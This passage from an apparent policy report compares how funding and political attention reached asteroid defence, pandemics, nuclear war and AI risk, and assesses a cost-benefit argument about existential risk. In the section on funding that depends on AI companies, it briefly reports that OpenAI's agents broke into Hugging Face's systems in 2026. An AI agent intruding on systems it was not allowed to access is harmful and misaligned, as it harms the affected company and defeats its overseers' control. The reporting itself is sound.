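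Money remained short even then. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that funding constraints had delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant oversaw the office in charge of planetary defence, with help from one contractor.

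The telescope is nearly complete. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and announced in October that its largest component, the sunshade, was ready (NASA, 2026). GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found the project within its official budget and schedule but worryingly short of reserves after detector faults and delays at a test facility. The team also found that it may need three observations to track each asteroid instead of the planned two.

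The project's lead scientist told Congress that the telescope could reach the 90 per cent target within 10 to 12 years, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). That would be between 2037 and 2040, up to 20 years after the deadline. Without the telescope, NASA expects to need at least 30 years.

Asteroids were still an unusually easy case. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts the programme's cost at about $200 million a year, or some 60 cents per American. At $10 million per life, the 4,000 American lives in Chevalier's estimate are worth $40 billion, against $3 billion of spending, so the United States could justify paying for the programme alone, without a treaty or contributions from anyone else. NASA could also tell Congress each year how many asteroids it had found and how many it had left to find, and nobody had a reason to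 hide them.

### Pandemics

Governments have spent far more on pandemics than on asteroids, but much of the funding starts after an outbreak and does not last. World Bank officials call this a cycle of "panic and neglect".

In 1992 a panel of the US Institute of Medicine warned that new infectious diseases were a growing threat. Congress committed large sums to preparedness only after the anthrax letters of 2001, when it began to give state and local health departments about $940 million a year for emergencies. By the time Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the annual grant had fallen to about $675 million, a cut of roughly half after inflation.

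SARS killed almost 800 people in 2003, and a deadly bird flu began to spread in Asia soon afterwards. Congress responded with about $6 billion for the 2006 fiscal year, mostly for flu vaccines and drugs. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it approved $5.4 billion of emergency money in December 2014, including about $1 billion to help poorer countries detect and stop outbreaks over the next five years. By early 2018 the money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries.

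Covid-19 was a far larger shock, but it did not produce a lasting budget on the same scale. In 2022 the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, the request that Shulman and Thornley used to cost their programme. Congress did not pass it, although it was only about half of 1 per cent of the $16 trillion that Cutler and Summers estimated Covid-19 would cost the United States.

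International funding followed a similar course. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance. That year donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. By the end of 2024 they had promised it roughly $3 billion, which would cover less than four months of the estimated shortfall.

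The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It calls for countries to strengthen their defences and share vaccines more fairly, but commits none of them to a fixed sum. The member states postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the products companies develop from them. No country could ratify the agreement until the annex was settled.

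The United States took no part in the final negotiations. It had been the WHO's largest donor but left in January 2026. It had already dismantled USAID, the aid agency that paid for much of the US work on outbreaks abroad. In 2025 the health department also cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine and began to wind down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million.

The same department announced $500 million that year for a new vaccine programme based on an older method, which uses whole inactivated viruses. The two sums nearly cancel out in a budget, but they may not buy equal protection. Manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus within weeks, whereas the older method usually takes longer. The new programme aims for vaccines that work against many strains, which would be a great advantage if it succeeds.

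### Nuclear war

The bombings of 1945 showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. The argument that a nuclear war might starve people all over the world dates from 1983, when Carl Sagan and other scientists published their first studies of nuclear winter. Foundations responded quickly. Carnegie Corporation of New York's count of its grants to reduce nuclear dangers starts in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation began to fund work on global security in 1984.

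In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon credits the two foundations and some smaller ones with supporting the experts who worked out what to do about unsecured weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. Krepon belonged to that community, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but government money did follow when Congress authorised up to $400 million in 1991 to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of that fall, and grants to think tanks probably explain very little of it.

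Foundation funding has since declined. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, gives these totals, citing a database of peace and security grants.

| Year | Philanthropic funding |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

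MacArthur was the largest source, providing about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for independent groups in the field by its own estimate. It announced in early 2021 that it would leave the field, and made its last grants in 2023. The totals had already dropped by 60 per cent between 2018 and 2020, so the announcement cannot have caused most of the decline. Part of the drop may be due to bookkeeping, since a foundation can record a multi-year grant entirely in the year it awards it.

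MacArthur left because it saw no way to reach its goal. In 2015 it had made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes the goal as a stronger and more stable nuclear order by 2025, or an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. A review found that its grantees had produced credible policy ideas and helped keep governments talking, but that the foundation had no "line-of-sight" to the goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the board acknowledged significant evidence of its grantees' impact but judged the goal out of reach.

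Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* lists other Big Bets, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate change, that were due to end between 2024 and 2026. Some of these had nothing to do with catastrophe, so the nuclear programme would have faced a decision about whether to continue however large the risk was. A later evaluation for MacArthur Foundation described the nuclear programme as having ended "at a sensitive moment", with global risks heightened.

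Other funders have replaced some of the money. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that a gap of about $5 million a year would remain after 2023, even with newcomers such as Longview Philanthropy. If MacArthur had been providing about $15 million, or 45 per cent of the 2020 total, Toma expected others to replace roughly two-thirds of it. Toma also thought filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was already neglected before MacArthur left.

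Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) reports that the January round went to 20 organisations. Eight of them received about $3 million in total through a consortium that Carnegie formed in 2025 with Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens. This is a partial recovery at best, since the whole round is less than a third of the field's funding in 2021, though other grants will add to the year's total.

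The risk of nuclear war has not fallen along with the funding. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, a week after Carnegie announced its grants. Governments still spend far more than foundations, and the United States alone spends over $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of weapons and nuclear material. But governments rarely pay outsiders to question their plans for using nuclear weapons, so foundation money may be hard to replace even when the sums are small.

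### Why asteroids went faster

These cases are all risks that someone has paid to reduce, because a danger that has never been funded has no budget history to study. Looking only at funded risks probably makes gaps seem to close faster than they usually do. The records are also mostly American.

How fast each gap closed had little to do with the size of the danger. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000, far below his figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Yet the only target anyone met was for asteroids. Larger risks can still attract more money, and governments have spent much more on pandemics in total. But the asteroid gap was smaller to begin with, and a few million dollars a year closed much of it.

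Spending is also a poor measure of how much risk it removes. Between 2014 and 2018 NASA's planetary defence budget nearly doubled, but the part that paid for searches fell from $40.5 million to $35 million because the rest went to DART. Even a complete survey protects people only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and somebody can then deflect it or evacuate the area.

The survey has a great advantage over pandemic defences because most of its work lasts. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually predict its path for decades. If Congress had stopped paying in 2011, the world would have kept nearly all the benefit of finding the large asteroids. By contrast, a health department soon loses trained staff when its grant ends, and vaccines expire. Pandemic preparation therefore needs money in every budget, including those passed when voters have stopped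 thinking about disease.

How the money arrives also affects whether it lasts. Emergency bills after SARS and Ebola provided billions of dollars quickly but created few lasting commitments. Planetary defence grew through NASA's ordinary budget and eventually got its own budget line, with staff and contractors who had reasons to defend it. That route was slow and depended on astronaut programmes that NASA later abandoned, but the funding continued after those programmes ended.

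A measurable target helped only where the funder could reach it. NASA missed its 2020 deadline by a wide margin, and in response Congress told it to prioritise NEO Surveyor and report every year until it reaches 90 per cent. It was clear how many asteroids were left and what kind of telescope would find them. MacArthur's goal depended on the governments of nuclear-armed states, which its grantees could advise but not direct. When those governments did not cooperate, checking progress against its target gave the foundation a reason to leave.

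## How fast money and political attention have reached AI risk

Nobody can count the work that remains on AI risk the way NASA can estimate how many large asteroids it has yet to find. Anyone asking whether the gap is closing therefore has to look mainly at spending and at what governments have agreed to. Donors expect to give at least 37 times as much to work on AI risk in 2026 as the world spent on it in 2020. Governments also paid the subject far more attention in 2026, though the best-known results so far are voluntary promises and draft laws.

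### The totals since 2020

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) put the figure at around $50 million. Several people have produced totals for later years, but they counted different things.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The whole world, by Ord's estimate |
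| 2023 | $80 million | Three large grantmakers |
| 2024 | $111 million | Grantmakers, plus a US government programme |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving alone, by its own count |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving alone, by its own count |
| 2025 | $566 million | Thirteen funders, with two entries missing |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion expected | The same thirteen funders |

The 2023 figure and the lower 2024 figure come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant databases that counts only research on risks from advanced AI. The thirteen-funder totals are sums of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, last updated on 1 November.

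Estimates of 2024 funding depend heavily on definitions. The survey attributes $63.6 million to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, which includes computer security and the training of new researchers. Comparing the survey's 2024 total of $111 million with the $566 million for 2025 suggests a fivefold increase. With Coefficient Giving's own figure, the 2024 total is about $216 million and the increase is 2.6-fold.

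Coefficient Giving's own figures are the most consistent. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which would be about six times the 2024 amount. AI safety funding has grown as much since 2020 as NASA's asteroid budget did over most of a decade.

### How firm the 2026 figure is

The $1.85 billion mixes money that funders have already awarded with plans, targets and guesses.

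| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Forecast of its commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Most it plans to give, including to other causes |
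| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication to Manifund |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mixed |
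| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

More than half of the total comes from one forecast. By the start of November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million of AI and related grants for 2026. Manifund identifies three more grants, worth at least $240 million together, that the database leaves out. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The identifiable grants therefore total about $527 million, just over half of the expected $1 billion. The remaining grants may well exist, since Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone.

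Commitments can also cover several years of spending. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. If both spend their grants evenly, they will spend about $58 million of the $138 million in the first year.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest newcomer and the hardest to assess. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Its programme covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Some of this work has little to do with catastrophe, so even if the foundation gives the whole $250 million, only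 part of it should count as spending on existential risk.

The table counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which now makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons draws on other funds in the list. Manifund does not expect the overlap to matter much. The 2025 total is too low because it omits a German fund and Astralis, which had begun making grants by then.

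### What governments and companies spend

Nearly all this money comes from private donors, and the largest of them took AI risk seriously years before most governments did. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, set it up to support the long-term survival of sentient life. The growth of such funds is therefore weak evidence that near-term institutions are correcting their own underspending on existential risk. Government and company budgets are a better measure of that.

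The known government budgets for AI safety are small. The UK government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but didn't say how many years the money would cover. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American counterpart in its 2024 budget. Another of the US government's main contributions was the National Science Foundation's programme on AI safety, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step. It was worth $20 million over two years, and a charity, Open Philanthropy, paid a quarter of that.

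Some newer programmes also combine public and private money. The British institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. Nvidia, the chip company, promised in October 2026 to give British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but they cannot use it to pay salaries.

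AI developers probably spend more on safety than any government does, but estimates of how much are poor. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* multiplied the likely size of the safety teams at four companies by their likely salaries, then doubled the result to cover other costs, which gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate dates from when Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees, and it probably allowed too little for computing power even then.

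Anyone making a better estimate would still have to decide what counts as safety. The survey credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. This method makes models less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, so companies have a strong incentive to fund such work. They have less incentive to fund protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and a total that combined the two would hide any shortfall in the second.

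Developers' funding for outside researchers is easier to see. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint safety fund of just over $10 million. As of November 2026, the fund had named no new recipients that year, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

### Safety spending beside AI investment

Spending on AI itself has grown rapidly over the same years. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Most of the increase is for AI data centres.

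Safety funding grew faster than investment in percentage terms, rising from about $1.40 for every $1,000 of investment to $2.50. In dollars, though, investment grew by $330 billion and safety funding by $1.3 billion.

The ratio of safety spending to spending on advancing AI may be no better than it was in 2020. Hilton guessed that the world then spent about £10 billion (roughly $13 billion) a year on advancing AI, assuming that the British company DeepMind accounted for a tenth of the total. By that estimate, $50 million for safety was almost $4 for every $1,000 spent on advancing AI. The comparison is rough, because Hilton extrapolated from one company's running costs and would have accepted any total from $1 billion to $340 billion.

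The right amount to spend on safety depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, so a low ratio does not by itself show underinvestment. But investment on this scale suggests that powerful systems will arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety work.

A more demanding benchmark is 1 per cent of US GDP, which Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), puts at roughly $290 billion. The donors' $1.85 billion is less than a hundred and fiftieth of that. But the 1 per cent figure comes from Jones's model, and in the corrected version of that model, optimal spending is zero under his main parameter values. The distance from 1 per cent is therefore a poor measure of the funding gap.

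Shulman and Thornley's programme provides a much lower benchmark. It allows up to $10 billion over ten years for research on AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year, and donors expect to exceed that rate in 2026. This is the best evidence that the funding gap for AI has narrowed. But Shulman and Thornley were estimating what such work might cost, and did not claim that further spending would be wasted.

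By the same measure, the gap could widen even as funding multiplies. If researchers have to finish $10 billion of work in three years instead of ten, they need $3.3 billion a year, and the donors' $1.85 billion covers only 56 per cent. Coefficient Giving says shorter forecasts are a main reason for increasing its own funding. It thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and cites the speed of recent progress and the leading companies' revenue growth.

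Whether the gap is closing also depends on its initial size. Donors plan to add $1.3 billion in 2026. If $3 billion was justified in 2025, the gap widens only if that amount rises by more than 43 per cent. If $30 billion was justified, a rise of just over 4 per cent is enough to widen it.

### What governments did in 2026

The most concrete American step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

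Unlike most international declarations, these commitments have deadlines that are close and easy to check. They also commit the companies to paying for safety work themselves. But they are voluntary, so a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law.

Binding rules would have to come from Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

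| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm their models cause unintentionally, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

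The liability rule would do least against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage. The power to stop a release, or to slow every developer at once, would address the race between companies more directly. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward granting that power and has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

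International action was broader but weaker. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google and Meta had joined the White House Accord.

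Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can put the subject on the agenda but has no power to make any state agree.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that runaway growth in AI abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk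 that an outlet of that authority had used. Such a statement may lead to legislation, and it makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials would never discuss shared limits.

None of these steps yet requires AI companies to do anything. Binding rules could still follow quickly if one of the bills passes or China enacts its standards. Even then, the asteroid case is a reason for caution, because Congress gave NASA a legal deadline in 2005 and then provided no money to meet it.

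### Whether the field can use the money

Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the worst AI risks in 2022, two-thirds of them in technical research, though he thought the total could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. The technical workforce has therefore grown perhaps fivefold, while funding has grown at least 37-fold. Some of the extra money pays for computing power, higher salaries and policy work rather than more technical researchers.

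Grantmakers are in short supply too. In its May 2026 appeal for applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving claimed that a new recruit would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. It said that if it hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

One commenter doubted this. He had been one of the temporary recommenders who help the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, and he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why the largest funder in the field couldn't find such opportunities if part-time recommenders could do so in a month or two. Coefficient Giving replied that some of these groups were trying to find other donors, some could use the money well but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for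 its staff to reassess them.

If a group is waiting in a queue, money is going unspent for lack of staff, and hiring would fix that. Hiring would not help if the group's next project falls below the funder's standard, because then the marginal value of money has dropped. It is unclear from the exchange which explanation is more common.

There is still too little money to fund every good proposal for a small AI risk project. In July 2026, a new programme called grantmaking.ai gave its whole $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it.

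Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage by making larger grants with fewer checks. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026. This approach lets the same number of staff give out more money, but leaves them less time to notice a project that might do harm.

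Other funders have had trouble managing their growth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted to "confusion and uncertainty", and some applicants the evaluators had recommended did not get their money through that process.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models the effects of a large increase in AI safety funding. In its base case, the money available each year jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when donors can sell their shares in AI companies, but the field can use only $0.92 billion well that year. About $20 billion piles up by the end of 2032, and the field can absorb the full amount from 2033.

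Some of this is already out of date. The model starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, less than half the total of Manifund's entries, because it uses a stricter definition of AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the model estimates the whole field can use in 2028. Either the field can grow faster than Chuzeville assumed, or some of the new money is going to work he would not count. The direction of his result is still plausible. If each grantmaker can distribute $30 million to $100 million a year, distributing $6.84 billion a year would take 68 to 228 grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on its AI-focused teams.

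Organisations also take time to build capacity, which is a reason to fund them before they can use money at full efficiency. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to these organisations than money in two years, because they need months to hire and plan. The funder is enlarging the field now in case much more donor money arrives.

### Funding that depends on AI companies

That wave would come mostly from the companies whose products cause the concern. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge that Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values at $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The company is also placing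 5 per cent of its shares in a new Public Benefit Fund.

Some employees could give soon, since *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff were free to sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. But no one has said how much of all this will go to AI safety, and founders can keep their pledge by giving to hospitals or universities.

Before the sale, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would add $37 billion to annual donations. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, used a similar figure of roughly $40 billion for all causes in an interview described in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

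These sums change with the stock market. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which raised the value of the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $131 billion. That one-day gain of $19 billion is ten times what all the listed funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A fall in the share price could remove as much as quickly. The main US share indexes hit seven-month lows as the company's shares rose (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

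The field has lost a major donor before. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had granted about $32 million for AI safety by August. The exchange went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

The Next Web warns that independent scrutiny of AI could come to depend on AI share prices. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which relies on philanthropic grants, as one of two outside investigators. The Next Web argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for such work will shrink as the need for it grows.

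A fall in the shares would reduce donations, but whether it also increased the need for them would depend on its cause. If AI progress had stalled, the danger in the next few years would probably be lower, and losing some safety funding would matter less. If competition had cut profits while the technology kept improving, the danger would remain, and companies under pressure might take more risks.

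For now the dependence is limited. Coefficient Giving's money comes overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, other donors gave over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Coefficient Giving's share of the money in Manifund's list should fall from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one couple.

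Donors with shares in AI companies may also hesitate to fund critics of those companies. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, when Coefficient Giving and its main donors invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they support.

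## What a government following cost-benefit analysis would leave undone

Donors still pay for most of the work on AI risk outside AI companies. Shulman and Thornley claim that if governments took over and funded every measure against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war that passed a cost-benefit test, they would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy would. Such a policy treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss.

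Unlike a government following cost-benefit analysis, a strong longtermist government might pay researchers large salaries to abandon technologies that carry even a tiny existential risk. It might also train isolated colonies of people to rebuild civilisation after a collapse. It would fund this by raising taxes on consumption and cutting pensions, parks and many kinds of medical care. If these sacrifices reduced risk much more than the cost-benefit policy would, longtermists would have good reason to regret that voters would not accept them for long. If they reduced it only slightly more, longtermists could support the cost-benefit policy and lose almost nothing.

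### Where saving lives and preventing extinction coincide

A cost-benefit policy favours the measures that save the most lives per dollar in the near future, while a longtermist policy favours those that remove the most existential risk per dollar. Shulman and Thornley sketch a graph that plots measures on both criteria, and argue that many do well on each. AI safety research is near the top of many longtermists' lists, and it also protects people alive now, who would die in an AI catastrophe. The same is true of defences against engineered pandemics. But the graph is only an illustration, with provisional positions and no scale, so it is not evidence of how much the two policies overlap.

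Saving lives and reducing existential risk overlap much less for some risks than for others. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average and reduces existential risk by one point. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion, lowering its probability by one point saves about 50 million lives. But on Ord's figures only one such war in fifty would be existential, so this reduces existential risk by 0.02 points. Preventing the AI catastrophe therefore reduces existential risk by about 31 times as much per life saved as preventing nuclear war.

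Pandemics probably fall somewhere between the two. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) judged in a blog post that for every known risk except perhaps AI, outright extinction is much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scientific literature, it is likewise unclear whether nuclear war or pandemics could plausibly kill everyone. Outside AI, then, a cost-benefit policy would save lives mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would survive. The review adds that a civilisation that avoids those disasters will have more resources and be better at cooperating when it faces a worse one.

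### How much the rejected measures could add

Shulman and Thornley expect the measures that fail a cost-benefit test to be far less effective against existential risk than those that pass. They offer no data for this, but the test itself roughly limits how much risk the rejected measures could remove per dollar. If a life is valued at $10 million, the US government should fund anything that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe for less than about $18 trillion per percentage point, so every preventive measure it rejects costs more than that. If longtermists persuaded it to spend another 1 per cent of GDP a year on the rejected measures, the spending would total about $2.9 trillion over a decade and remove at most about 0.16 percentage points of risk, compared with the 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley think their own programme would remove.

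This supports their claim fairly well, but only for a government that puts a high value on lives. With their most cautious inputs, the threshold drops to about $6.5 trillion per point and the ceiling rises to 0.45 points, nearly as much as the whole programme achieves. Ord made a related objection, that he expected a government using traditional cost-benefit analysis to fund a much more modest package than theirs, which would leave more for longtermist arguments to justify.

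The ceiling is also not useful at extreme budgets. If the government spent 10 per cent of GDP a year on rejected measures, the ceiling would be 1.6 percentage points, most of the estimated 1.85 per cent risk for the decade. Nobody knows whether spending on that scale would reduce the risk by close to that much.

Cost-benefit analysis would justify some painful measures. A slowdown in AI development that cost the United States 1 per cent of GDP a year for five years, or $1.45 trillion in total, would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points. The measures the analysis would reject are mostly very expensive or barely effective, such as paying large fees to every country that lets the United States monitor its water for new pathogens.

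International cooperation would leave even less undone, because countries that share costs can afford measures that none would pay for alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of switching from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Climate change adds to existential risk indirectly, by worsening conflicts and weakening societies before some other disaster. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain, and that relying on them weakens the argument. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, cutting those chemicals was in America's interest even if it acted alone, and the benefits to America grew as other countries joined.

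### Measures that weaken or strengthen one another

The other reason to expect little from extra spending is that each measure against a risk leaves less of it for the next to remove. In Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example, the chance of an outbreak and the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe are both 10 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance, which removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. An early-warning network then halves the second, but this removes only 0.25 points. A third measure that halved the risk again would remove just 0.125. Once a government has funded every measure that passes its cost-benefit test, the next one can remove little risk.

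But this holds only when disaster requires both things to go wrong. Suppose instead that humanity faces two independent disasters, each with a 10 per cent chance of wiping us out. The chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Halving one risk raises it to 85.5 per cent, and then halving the other as well raises it to 90.25 per cent.

| | Two steps to one disaster | Two separate disasters |
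|---|---|---|
| Risk with no measures | 1% | 19% |
| Removed by halving one 10% chance | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Removed by then halving the other | 0.25 points | 4.75 points |

The second measure now does slightly more good than the first, because protection from one disaster is worth more to people who are less likely to die in the other. Shulman and Thornley multiply chances of survival in this way to get their total risk of 17 per cent, but they do not discuss what this implies for diminishing returns.

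The effect is tiny when the risks are 10 per cent, but very large when the risks are very large. If two disasters are each 90 per cent likely, halving one risk raises the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent, and then halving the other raises it to 30.25 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed therefore has less reason to accept the "almost as much" claim than someone who shares Ord's estimates.

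Measures against one risk can also reinforce each other. Stockpiled respirators and an alarm that signals when to hand them out each do little good without the other. Suppose each costs $30 billion and is worth $20 billion alone, but the two together are worth $100 billion. A government that evaluates them separately will buy neither, even though evaluating them together would justify buying both. A careful analyst can correct this mistake without appealing to future generations.

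### The weight on nuclear war

With a fixed budget, a longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics, since humanity would probably survive a nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley expect the move to change little, because the best work on AI and pandemics would already be funded. Their programme allocates at most $10 billion to nuclear war over the decade. Moving all of it to pandemic defences would raise that budget by about 3 per cent, but moving it to AI research would double the AI budget.

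It is also doubtful that longtermists should want the move. A war that humanity survived could leave it more exposed to the next threat and change the character of the societies that shape the future. GiveWell guessed in its post that civilisation would probably recover fully from a global catastrophe, but allowed some chance that it would not.

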